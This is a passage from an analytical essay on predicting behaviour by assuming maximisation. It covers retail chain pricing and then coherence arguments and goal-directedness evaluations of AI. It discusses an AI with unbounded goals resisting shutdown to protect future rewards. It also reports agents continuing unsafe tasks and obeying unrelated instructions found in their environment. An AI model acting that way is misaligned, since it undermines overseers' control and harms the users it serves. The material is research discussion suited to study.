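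DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that the main reason chains charge the same price everywhere is managerial inertia, meaning managers don't make a change even though it would pay for itself. One consultant told them that when computers made sophisticated pricing possible in the 1990s, chains had to choose between improving their sales and varying prices across stores, and they chose to improve their sales. A former executive said the typical manager's answer to pricing experts was "Your science does not solve my job." If inertia is the reason, the chains are not maximising profit.

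The view that chains maximise profit is easier to defend if setting local prices is costly. Chains that stand to gain more from local pricing do vary their prices more, as one would expect if it had a large fixed cost. But to explain the median chain's uniform prices, that cost would have to exceed $16 million a year. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt that it is so high, because a chain could gain a lot just by raising or lowering all the prices in a store by the same percentage, based on local income.

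Managers also worry about their brand, because customers who find a higher price in one branch than in another might feel cheated and stop shopping there. The British supermarket Asda told regulators that abandoning its national prices would be "commercial suicide". If this worry is justified, uniform prices maximise profit in the long run, and the $16.1 million is not a real loss. However, few shoppers compare prices in Akron, Ohio, with prices in Milwaukee. McDonald's and Starbucks vary their prices by location without much protest, and supermarkets do the same with petrol. Local pricing would also mostly mean discounts for poorer customers, which should be easier to defend than discounts for richer ones.

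Another possible explanation is that chains can't tell how demand differs between their stores. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, estimated demand for 2,000 brands using methods available to a sophisticated retailer. For the median brand, only 7.5 per cent of a chain's stores in a local area had an elasticity that differed from the chain's local average by more than the margin of error. They conclude that chains probably charge similar prices because demand is similar across stores and the differences are hard to detect, though they leave open whether some opportunities for profit remain.

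Under this explanation, chains would still want profit, and the forecaster's mistake would be about what they know. It explains similar prices at two stores in the same town well, but it is weaker for stores in different regions with very different customers, because income alone predicts fairly well how sensitive customers are to price. Also, a manager who wants the highest expected profit should act on the best available estimate, even if it is not statistically significant.

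The last explanation is that uniform prices soften competition. Li, Gordon and Netzer (2018), in *An Empirical Study of National vs. Local Pricing by Chain Stores*, examined three chains that together sold about 70 per cent of digital cameras in the United States. Two were electronics chains with national prices, and the third was a discount chain that set prices locally. If the two electronics chains priced locally, they would undercut each other wherever both had a store. Because each sets its national price with its other stores in mind, that price is higher than it would charge in towns where they compete, and both earn more there. They lose some profit in towns where they don't compete, because the national price is too low there.

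Li and colleagues calculated each electronics chain's profit under each combination of policies, in millions of dollars:

| | Second chain prices locally | Second chain prices nationally |
|---|---|---|
| **First chain prices locally** | First 307.6, second 104.1 | First 320.6, second 105.2 |
| **First chain prices nationally** | First 310.0, second 110.5 | First 323.9, second 112.8 |

Two of the three chains each earn more with national prices, whatever the other does. If both switch from local to national prices, their profits rise by 5.3 and 8.4 per cent. The third, a discount chain, earns more with local prices because it has many stores in places where neither of the others competes. All three were already using their most profitable policy, as we would expect if they maximised profit.

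But Li and colleagues had to assume that chains can commit to national prices, because otherwise each chain would be tempted to cut its prices in towns where they compete. That assumption is plausible for cameras, because customers can check prices online and both electronics chains promised to match their own online prices. It is less plausible for groceries in the years DellaVigna and Gentzkow studied, when most of the chains didn't post prices for individual items online. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that chains with more competitors nearby were no more likely to price uniformly, although they couldn't rule this explanation out.

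### Forecasting recessions and mergers

Suppose a chain has one store in each of two towns and pays 20 for each unit it sells. Demand is P = 100 − Q in the first town and P = 80 − Q in the second. The best local prices are 60 and 50, which earn 1,600 and 900, or 2,500 in total. The best single price for both towns is 55, which earns 2,450, or 2 per cent less.

Then a recession in the second town reduces demand to P = 60 − Q. A forecaster who assumed local pricing would expect the price to fall from 50 to 40 in the second town and stay at 60 in the first. With a single price, the chain's best response is to cut it from 55 to 50 in both towns. The forecaster would therefore expect too large a cut in the second town and miss the cut in the first, even though uniform pricing cost the chain so little.

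DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated how large these errors might be for real chains. If income per head fell by $2,000 in a single county, food prices there would fall by about 1 per cent under local pricing but by only 0.04 per cent under uniform pricing. A fall in income across California would lower prices in Nevada by 0.38 per cent, because some chains operate in both states, while the same fall in Nevada would hardly affect prices in California.

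García-Lembergman (2025), in *Multi-establishment Firms, Pricing and the Propagation of Local Shocks*, studied the fall in American house prices between 2007 and 2011. He found that when house prices fell by 10 per cent in distant counties served by the same chains, a county's food prices fell by about 1.4 per cent. Within a chain, prices fell no more in stores where the local housing market had collapsed than in other stores. This contradicts local pricing, but it fits a model in which each chain chooses the most profitable uniform price for all its stores. A forecaster can therefore still assume that a chain maximises profit, but with one price for all its stores as the only kind of pricing available to it.

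That correction doesn't work for every kind of change. According to Butters, Sacks and Seo, cited by García-Lembergman, chains raise local prices by the full amount of local taxes on cigarettes, spirits and soft drinks. Someone who had concluded that chains never vary their prices would have got this wrong. Perhaps chains keep the same mark-up everywhere rather than the same price. However, DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study which found that chain stores passed on less of Philadelphia's soft drink tax than independent shops did.

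Competition authorities can make a similar mistake about mergers, because they usually examine each local market separately and ask whether the merged firm could raise prices there. Suppose the two largest supermarket chains in a city want to merge. Prices may well rise sharply if the chains operate only in that city, but a uniform price may hardly rise if each chain also has many stores in other markets that stay competitive. The reason, which *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* (2022) derives mathematically, is that a chain with one national price sets its mark-up according to its average market share across all the places where it sells.

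Assuming that chains set prices locally can also lead a court to misread the evidence. When the supermarket chain Whole Foods wanted to buy its rival Wild Oats in 2007, a judge noted that Whole Foods charged essentially the same prices whether or not a Wild Oats was nearby. The judge took this as a sign that the two were not each other's main competitors. But as DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out, a chain with uniform prices would charge the same near a Wild Oats as elsewhere, even if Wild Oats were its only competitor.

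### Whether software has changed the pattern

If inertia or the difficulty of estimating demand explains uniform pricing, better software should reduce it. There were early signs of this. *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an early draft of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's paper, reports that drugstores and general merchandise chains roughly doubled the flexibility of their prices between 2006–08 and 2012–14. But they started from a low level. In the revised paper, the coefficients within these chains over the whole period were only 0.23 and 0.20.

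Pricing software has since become common. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) reports that a growing number of firms, including retailers, let algorithms set their prices. According to *Algorithmic Pricing Offers Risk and Reward for Grocery Retail* (Food Trade News, 2025), grocery software now recommends a daily price for each product in each store, and chains can divide their territory into dozens of small zones. The campaign group Groundwork Collaborative reports that the delivery company Instacart bought an AI pricing firm in 2022 and advertises that its software can raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. The largest online grocers already vary their prices between cities more than physical shops do.

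A chain that owns the software may still not set the best price in each store, because managers can ignore its recommendations or restrict it to a few zones. Prices may also have been less uniform in the past than they looked. Kim and Navarrete (2026) examined cereal, coffee and eggs over the same years as DellaVigna and Gentzkow, and found that prices did differ between cities within the same chain. The best test would be to repeat DellaVigna and Gentzkow's comparison on recent prices, to see whether the coefficient within food chains has risen from 0.09 towards 1. If it has, forecasts that assume local profit maximisation will now be more accurate than they were, while those that rely on the old finding of one price across a chain will be less accurate.

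## The argument that capable AI must maximise expected utility

Most of the Texas firms could have earned far more from the auction, and the retail chains may have lost millions a year by charging the same price everywhere. Some AI researchers have argued that highly capable AI systems would not behave like this. They reason that a system that failed to maximise in certain ways could be cheated by anyone, so a system clever enough to avoid this would have to act as if it maximised a goal. If they are right, forecasters can predict something important about how AI systems will behave before anyone builds them.

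### Expected utility

The philosopher Adam Bales introduces the idea in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. On average the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3, so someone who cared only about the average amount of money would take it.

But suppose a traveller has only £4 left and needs it for the bus home. She scores walking home with nothing at 0, taking the bus at 10, and taking the bus with £10 to spare at 12. These scores are her *utilities*. Refusing the bet gives her 10, while accepting gives her 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 on average, so she should refuse. Her *expected utility* is this average, with each score weighted by how likely she thinks the outcome is. If she thought the coin had a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, accepting would have an expected utility of 10.8, so she should accept.

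Expected utility maximisation is the strict choice rule that economists usually attribute to a goal-maximiser. Bales asks only whether advanced AI will behave as if it followed this rule, whatever goes on inside it, because that is all a forecaster needs to know.

### The money pump

Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It starts with C and 30 in cash. A trader offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A, and it pays 1 each time. It now has C again and 27 in cash. After ten rounds it has C and no cash, although nobody deceived it and it preferred what it got in each trade to what it gave up.

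Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No set of utilities fits the system's preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A system that ranked A first, B second and C third would pay at most 2, to get from C to A, and then stop trading.

The general argument relies on a mathematical result that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). They proved that an agent will behave as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions. Bales uses a version with four:

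- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
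- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, when the other 70 per cent is the same in both gambles.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched the argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, developed it. The argument is that capable systems avoid sure losses, and that a system that breaks any of the conditions can be led into one, as the money pump shows for transitivity. Capable systems will therefore meet all the conditions and behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bales adds that this conclusion is useful to a forecaster only if knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps predict what it will do. He judges that the argument fails at every step, but that weaker versions of it may succeed.

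### Whether every lapse leads to a sure loss

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an AI system ranks A above B above C, but considers C so terrible that it will not accept any risk of it. It would pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion risk of C. The penny buys a little safety, so paying it is not a sure loss, though it may look foolish.

Bales thinks a capable system might have such preferences. If it counted suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers, it might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler could then demand £100 to prevent such suffering. But the system might well decide that the swindler was probably lying and that £100 would do more to prevent suffering if spent elsewhere.

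Completeness is also in dispute. Suppose a system prefers a house to the same house with a broken window, but cannot compare either with a boat. It might swap the good house for the boat, then the boat for the damaged house, and end up worse off for certain. It could prevent this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up, without deciding how the boat compares with the houses. Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) collects published claims that anything other than an expected utility maximiser wastes resources, and disputes them. Bales suspects that the sure-loss argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model what an AI system does. One reason might be that a system that swaps the good house for the boat, then refuses the damaged house, behaves just like one that ranks the boat level with the good house.

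The gap over continuity does not necessarily defeat the argument. Forecasters could drop the condition and use a more general mathematical model, though that model would rule out less behaviour. Or they could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, as physicists do when they assume a vacuum, and bear in mind that it may not hold.

### Whether capable systems would avoid the losses

Developers try to make AI systems more capable, abandon the weaker ones, and increasingly use AI to improve AI. Bales accepts that this should make systems harder to exploit. Omohundro went further, writing that self-improving systems would "discover and eliminate their own irrationalities in ways that humans cannot" (quoted in Naudé 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*). Bales is not sure that AI systems would rewrite themselves to do this, and doubts that any amount of outside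 pressure would make them impossible to exploit.

Companies are under strong competitive pressure too, and many of them make decisions in a way that could be exploited. Suppose a board of three must choose a factory site. Alice ranks the sites Hull, Leeds, York; Bob ranks them Leeds, York, Hull; and Carol ranks them York, Hull, Leeds. By two votes to one, the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board's preferences are circular, like those of the money pump's victim. Boards still vote by majority, so Bales infers that either the danger is small in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it.

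The danger may be small because it is difficult to exploit someone's cyclic preferences. The trader has to know the victim's preferences, own the right goods and get the victim to keep trading. Fraudsters usually lie instead, and investors make money from people who know less than they do. Consistent preferences don't protect against either. A developer with limited time might therefore protect a system better by improving its understanding of finance than by removing every cycle from its preferences.

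Consistency also takes a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and a system that followed the rule exactly would need a probability for each combination. It can reduce the work by ignoring most of the facts, but then it will miss things that matter. Bales also reports evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the conditions than people do. Perhaps more intelligent creatures notice more differences between options, and so have more preferences to keep consistent.

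An AI system might not choose to build a consistent successor. Suppose the system exploited by the money pump designs a successor that ranks A above B and B above C. The successor will pay to swap C for A. But the original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor has paid to make things worse.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the pressure towards consistency still pushes systems towards having goals. Bales's replacement argument is similar but more cautious. He expects AI systems to be closer to expected utility maximisers than they would have been without the pressure, especially in situations they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them. He doesn't say how close.

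### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if capable systems did maximise expected utility, a forecaster might learn nothing from knowing this. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature maximises a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly the twitches it makes.

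The same construction works for any system. Let *h* be a complete history of what the system observes and does, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the system would in fact take at that point,

U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A utility function that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to anything else always gives the system the highest possible score. For the victim of the money pump, it gives 1 for accepting all thirty trades and 0 for refusing any of them, so the victim counts as a perfect maximiser even though it lost all its money.

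Suppose someone gives the exploited system more cash and asks a forecaster whether it will accept a thirty-first trade. A utility function that assigns 1 to accepting all thirty-one trades fits everything the system has done, but so does one that assigns 1 to accepting thirty and refusing the next, and the two lead to opposite predictions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

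Bales gives a less artificial example. Someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Though this looks like a money pump, the person may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Assumptions about beliefs can explain the trades just as easily. A system that wanted only money might make them if it believed that a fourth trade would bring in a fortune. Similarly, economists who can assume any hidden cost can explain any price.

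Shah also considers a world where an AI system could predict everything exactly. The system would have no use for probabilities, so the conditions about gambles would hardly matter and the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. But if advanced AI is dangerous in an uncertain world, we should expect it to be dangerous in a predictable one too. The danger must therefore come from what the system ranks highly, which the theorem does not specify.

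Bales says forecasters have to restrict the utility functions an AI system might have to make the argument informative. They could do this by studying how current training methods shape behaviour, or by arguing that capable systems tend to have simple goals. But the argument was attractive because it seemed to let forecasters make predictions without such knowledge.

Shah's own test of whether a system has a goal is whether the goal predicts its behaviour in new situations. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* he compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the consequences of each move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. The goal of winning predicts how the first program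 responds to the change, but not how the second does. One could say that the second program's goal is to follow its table, and Shah admits that he has no theory that excludes such goals.

### When no better model exists

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's logic is sound but argues that he misses a connection between consistency and goals. On this view, we should describe a system as a maximiser only if some process of optimisation produced it and we have no better way to predict it. That excludes the twitching creature, because we can predict its behaviour just by knowing that it twitches. We can best predict a system that does qualify by asking what we would do if we had its goals.

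Shah answered that this reflects our ignorance more than it reflects the system. People who know nothing about computers may talk as if their laptops wanted things, and may have no better model, but they don't expect their laptops to take over the world, nor should they. Even the best available model deserves less trust in extreme situations.

People also tend to find better ways to predict a system once they look at how it works. Shah mentions OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. Someone who knew only that its goal was to win would expect it to respond sensibly to any tactic. But if they also knew how it had learned, they could predict that it would probably do badly against tactics it had never encountered, such as standing still to become invisible.

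A different reply, from Yudkowsky, is that Shah's objection ignores how AI systems are made. Developers usually score a system on its results, so training will penalise one that goes round in circles and wastes resources. Training is very unlikely to produce a system that values paying thirty fees above all else. This is a good reason to set aside the strangest utility functions, but it depends on the claim that developers reward results, which is not part of the theorem. Shah agrees that people will probably build AI systems with goals, and objects only to treating this as mathematically proven.

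The added claim matters because consistent trading depends on what the traders care about. A class of teenagers playing with a pretend stock market might not care how much pretend money they finish with, and might all enjoy making prices spell out silly numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. If a few pupils wanted the money, the others would soon run out of it and prices would start to make sense. The outcome depends on whether anyone wants money and whether the game removes players who lose it.

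### Ngo and Yudkowsky on advance predictions

In 2021 the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how dangerous advanced AI would be. Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped humans to survive on the savanna and yet they had reached the moon.

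Ngo asked for successful predictions that someone had made using the theory. Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't tend to happen a lot", because people had usually already made the same predictions from common sense. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. He said that nobody is impressed by that prediction because everyone already knew it, but that without the theory nothing would explain why people enjoy sex rather than rolling down hills.

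He similarly predicted that people will want some things more than others and think some outcomes more likely than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it. He also predicted that an AI system trained until it can solve many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood when it divides limited resources between competing plans.

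Ngo thought that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts already known, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to lead to discoveries in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem, which says roughly that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed to him "cheap and indeed invalid". He said he would have loved to have detailed, confirmed predictions, but there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He thought people had to reason from those as well as they could, with less confidence than a physicist has in rejecting a perpetual motion machine.

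Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory, since a theory that explains known facts is better than one that doesn't. But his examples don't show that expected utility theory can forecast the behaviour of an unfamiliar system. His prediction about the regulation is good because he had already assumed the person wants money, and even then it gives only a direction. The Texas firms presumably wanted money too, but nobody could have predicted from that alone that most of them would ask too high a price.

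Yudkowsky later argued that Ngo was holding utility theory to the wrong standard. He compared it to calculus, where people ask whether the planets move as a particular equation describes, not what calculus itself has predicted. Likewise, he thought the question should be whether AI systems will resemble the abstract maximiser. Ngo accepted this standard for calculus because its use in mechanics is so clearly defined. He wanted advance predictions as a sign that utility theory, applied to real minds, was equally well defined and not just an evocative metaphor.

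A reader of the debate proposed a testable prediction about bacteria, which convert some chemicals into others, often by routes that run in both directions. If a cell uses its resources efficiently, we should be able to assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. In particular, the cell should not use energy to turn one chemical into another and back again. If biologists found an exception, the reader expected them to discover a useful function that the model had left out, such as keeping a concentration steady. If they looked and found no such function, that would count heavily against the theory. Without this last condition, any waste could be attributed to a function nobody has found yet.

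### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended expected utility theory to cases without known probabilities, thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside what he called a small world, according to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017). In a small world, a decision-maker can always work out in advance what they would do after any news they might receive. In a large world, they have to leave some of those decisions until the news arrives.

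Savage needed this restriction because he expected people to begin with inconsistent opinions. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his own answers to a puzzle about gambles broke the rules, Savage revised them until they were consistent. A person can do this for a handful of gambles, and Binmore counts nearly any game as a small world. But no scientist can do it for every possible discovery, and few bankers had thought through the credit crunch of 2007–08 before it happened. When something unforeseen happens, it may be sensible to think again from the beginning, which the theory doesn't allow.

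Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who use flat geometry on a round earth. The angles of a triangle add up to almost exactly 180 degrees if it is drawn in a field, but to noticeably more if it is drawn across a continent.

He also warns that consistent beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a gambler feels lucky and bets on red at roulette as if it had a 60 per cent chance of winning. The true chance on a wheel with one zero is 18 in 37, or just under 49 per cent. If all her other bets agree with this belief, nobody can offer her a set of bets that loses for certain, but she will still lose about £27 on average for every thousand £1 bets on red. A system could therefore avoid sure losses and meet every condition in the theorem while doing very badly.

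Naudé concluded from the small-world restriction that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow applications, such as chatbots and search engines, and that worries about AI systems' goals may therefore be less urgent. Language model agents now carry out long and varied tasks with tools, so the claim about narrow applications is out of date. Even without this change, the claim about urgency was doubtful, because if the theory describes behaviour well only in small worlds, a system that operates in a large one may be harder to predict.

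### Forecasts from competence and forecasts from goals

Some forecasts assume only that a system is good at a task. A strong chess program will beat a weak player, and a good coding agent told to make a program run faster will probably succeed. Developers will also probably have trained the system out of wasteful loops that occur often and lower its score. These forecasts depend little on what the system ultimately values, because someone else has set the task and the forecaster has seen the system do similar ones.

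Other forecasts depend on what the system values, and over what period. Bales describes a utility function that adds one point for every game of chess won, with no limit on where, when or how many. A program that maximises this function may play exactly the same moves as an equally strong program that values only winning the current game. But if the operators want to switch both off when the game ends, the first program would lose the points from all its future games, while the second would gain nothing by staying on. The prediction that AI systems will protect themselves or gather resources as instrumental goals therefore fits the first program much better than the second.

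The goal also has to be stable. If a program valued future wins only during tournaments, a forecaster who had studied it only then would wrongly predict what it did the rest of the time. To find out whether the goal was stable, the forecaster would need to watch the program outside tournaments or learn how its developers had trained it.

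## Measuring how well a goal predicts language model agents

Bales expects outside pressure to bring AI systems closer to maximising a goal, but he doesn't say how close. Other researchers have tried to measure this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and introduces a score for how much it helps.

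### Scoring a candidate goal

A strict maximiser never makes mistakes, so a single slip would refute the hypothesis that a system is one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a noisy maximiser, which takes better actions more often but not always. If u(a) is how well action *a* serves the goal on average, the noisy maximiser takes *a* with probability

p(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(a′)),

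where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how reliable it is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect maximiser.

The researcher picks the β that best predicts what the system actually did, then compares the result with random guessing. If there are N available actions,

score = average of ln p(action taken) − ln(1/N).

MacDermott and colleagues call this *maximum entropy goal-directedness* because the noisy maximiser behaves as randomly as possible for a given level of success, so using it as a model assumes as little as possible about the system. The score is in nats, a unit of information.

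Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and turns towards a piece of cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting noisy maximiser does the same, which takes a β of about 2.2 if cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0. The mouse's score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37.

A mouse equally likely to turn either way would score 0, and one that always turned towards the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0.37 means that a record of ten turns, nine towards the cheese and one away, is about 40 times as likely if the mouse is the noisy maximiser as it is if the mouse turns at random.

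A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the goal predicts its turns perfectly, only in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The highest possible score rises with the number of available actions, reaching about 1.39 when there are four, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If the cheese is on the left in 90 per cent of trials, a mouse that always turns left finds it 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.37, just like the first mouse. But the rule "it turns left" predicts every turn and would score the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem in their example by putting the cheese on each side equally often, so this mouse would score 0. A forecaster who can't control the setup like this has to score the habit as well as the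 goal.

### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, the researcher chooses something the system might care about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and looks for the goal involving it that best predicts the system's behaviour. In the cheese example, there are effectively only three candidates: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

The list can't include the system's own actions because, as Shah objected, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Leaving out the actions solves the problem for a mouse in a maze, but MacDermott and colleagues admit that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes, because the text consists of the model's actions.

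Even a sensible list of candidate goals can lead a forecaster to the wrong one. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal area without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving would succeed and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing any goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if its goal were to reach only those. A forecaster who relied on the best-fitting goal might have expected the agent to give up if someone blocked those squares, when it would have gone to the others.

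The calculation also requires a researcher to test other behaviours in the same environment, and it may take too much computing power for complicated tasks. Evaluations of language models have mostly used simpler comparisons.

### Whether language models use all their ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study led from Google DeepMind, asked whether a model that has been told to do something uses all the ability it has. They scored each model by

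(actual result − result of acting at random) / (best result its abilities allow − result of acting at random).

This score resembles the one for the Texas electricity firms, except that 100 per cent means the best the model itself could do, not the best possible result. A weak model can therefore score 100 per cent on a task it does badly.

The tests used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one test, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but a typical reading was wrong by nearly 10 per cent, so it needed several readings of each. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how accurately it could measure. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that always measured with that accuracy and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

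Suppose that towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, that the model can measure blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, and that its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random choice, so it scores 75 per cent. A forecaster who knew the model's abilities and assumed it would use them fully would predict towers 0.5 cm too tall on average.

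Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any. Because the errors were about 1 cm, the two readings gave almost no indication of which block was taller.

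The amount of text the models had to keep track of did not fully explain why they did worse on the larger tasks. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

The models may also have been pursuing another goal. Developers may have trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would give them a reason to measure less. The forecaster would then be wrong about the goal, not about how well the model pursues it. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility. But unless forecasters specify in advance how much weight the model gives to brevity, they can use it to explain any shortfall.

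The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and on a further test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. A model's score on one task is therefore some guide to its effort on another. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues think it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields to establish that the score has predictive power.

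### Reading a map inside the model

A model can also miss its goal because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this kind of error from other causes of failure by reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved one square at a time through a maze towards a goal. The model received the whole maze as text, so the researchers could work out the best moves.

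About 97 per cent of the model's moves were among the best available in the smallest mazes (7 by 7 squares), compared with about 79 per cent in the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the goal and not to a quirk of the layout.

The model's behaviour with keys was harder to explain. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. In another set of mazes, two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, although the goal gives no reason to prefer either route. Arghal and colleagues tentatively suggest that it did so because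 keys usually matter in games. A forecaster who knew that about games would have predicted the model's choice better than one who knew only the goal.

The researchers read the model's beliefs by training a small second network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. These mistakes seem to come from false beliefs, as when Newell's diner has the wrong address. But some of the matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.

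The reconstructed map was less useful than the real one for predicting the model's moves, though it helped to explain the mistakes afterwards. Averaged over the five maze sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were right for the real maze and 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that they lost information by reducing a blurred picture to a single position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed map fitted the moves better than the real maze did, but this also let more moves count as correct.

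The researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once. Just after the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But it got all of the first five moves right in at most about 7 per cent of cases. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity to match a maze with the goal somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they altered every layer of the network at once, so they haven't shown that the model acts on the specific activity the probes read.

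### Newer models

More recent models stick to an assigned goal better in some tests. In Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), language models managed a simulated share portfolio. They were told to pursue one goal, such as profit, while messages urged them towards another, such as lower emissions. Every model drifted from its assigned goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading.

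Agents may even follow instructions too closely. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where continuing was unsafe or unworkable. The models, including GPT-5, were inclined to continue anyway in about 81 per cent of cases on average, though they completed the tasks less often than that. A forecaster who assumed that the agents wanted only to carry out the instruction would have done well here, unlike one who expected them to weigh safety too.

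An agent can also achieve its goal while doing things the goal doesn't require. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents working from a computer's command line would use relevant hints in their surroundings and ignore unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 completed 73 per cent of tasks on a standard test, but on the new test it did what was asked and no more in only 23 per cent of cases, often because it finished the task and also carried out the unrelated instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70 per cent on the standard test and 72 per cent on the new one. The assigned task therefore predicts success about equally well for both agents, but it predicts the rest of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour much better than the rest of GPT-5.5's.

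An agent's capability also limits how well its goal predicts its behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the maze until the agent came near them, even GPT-5.1 needlessly retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen.

### Is there anything to measure?

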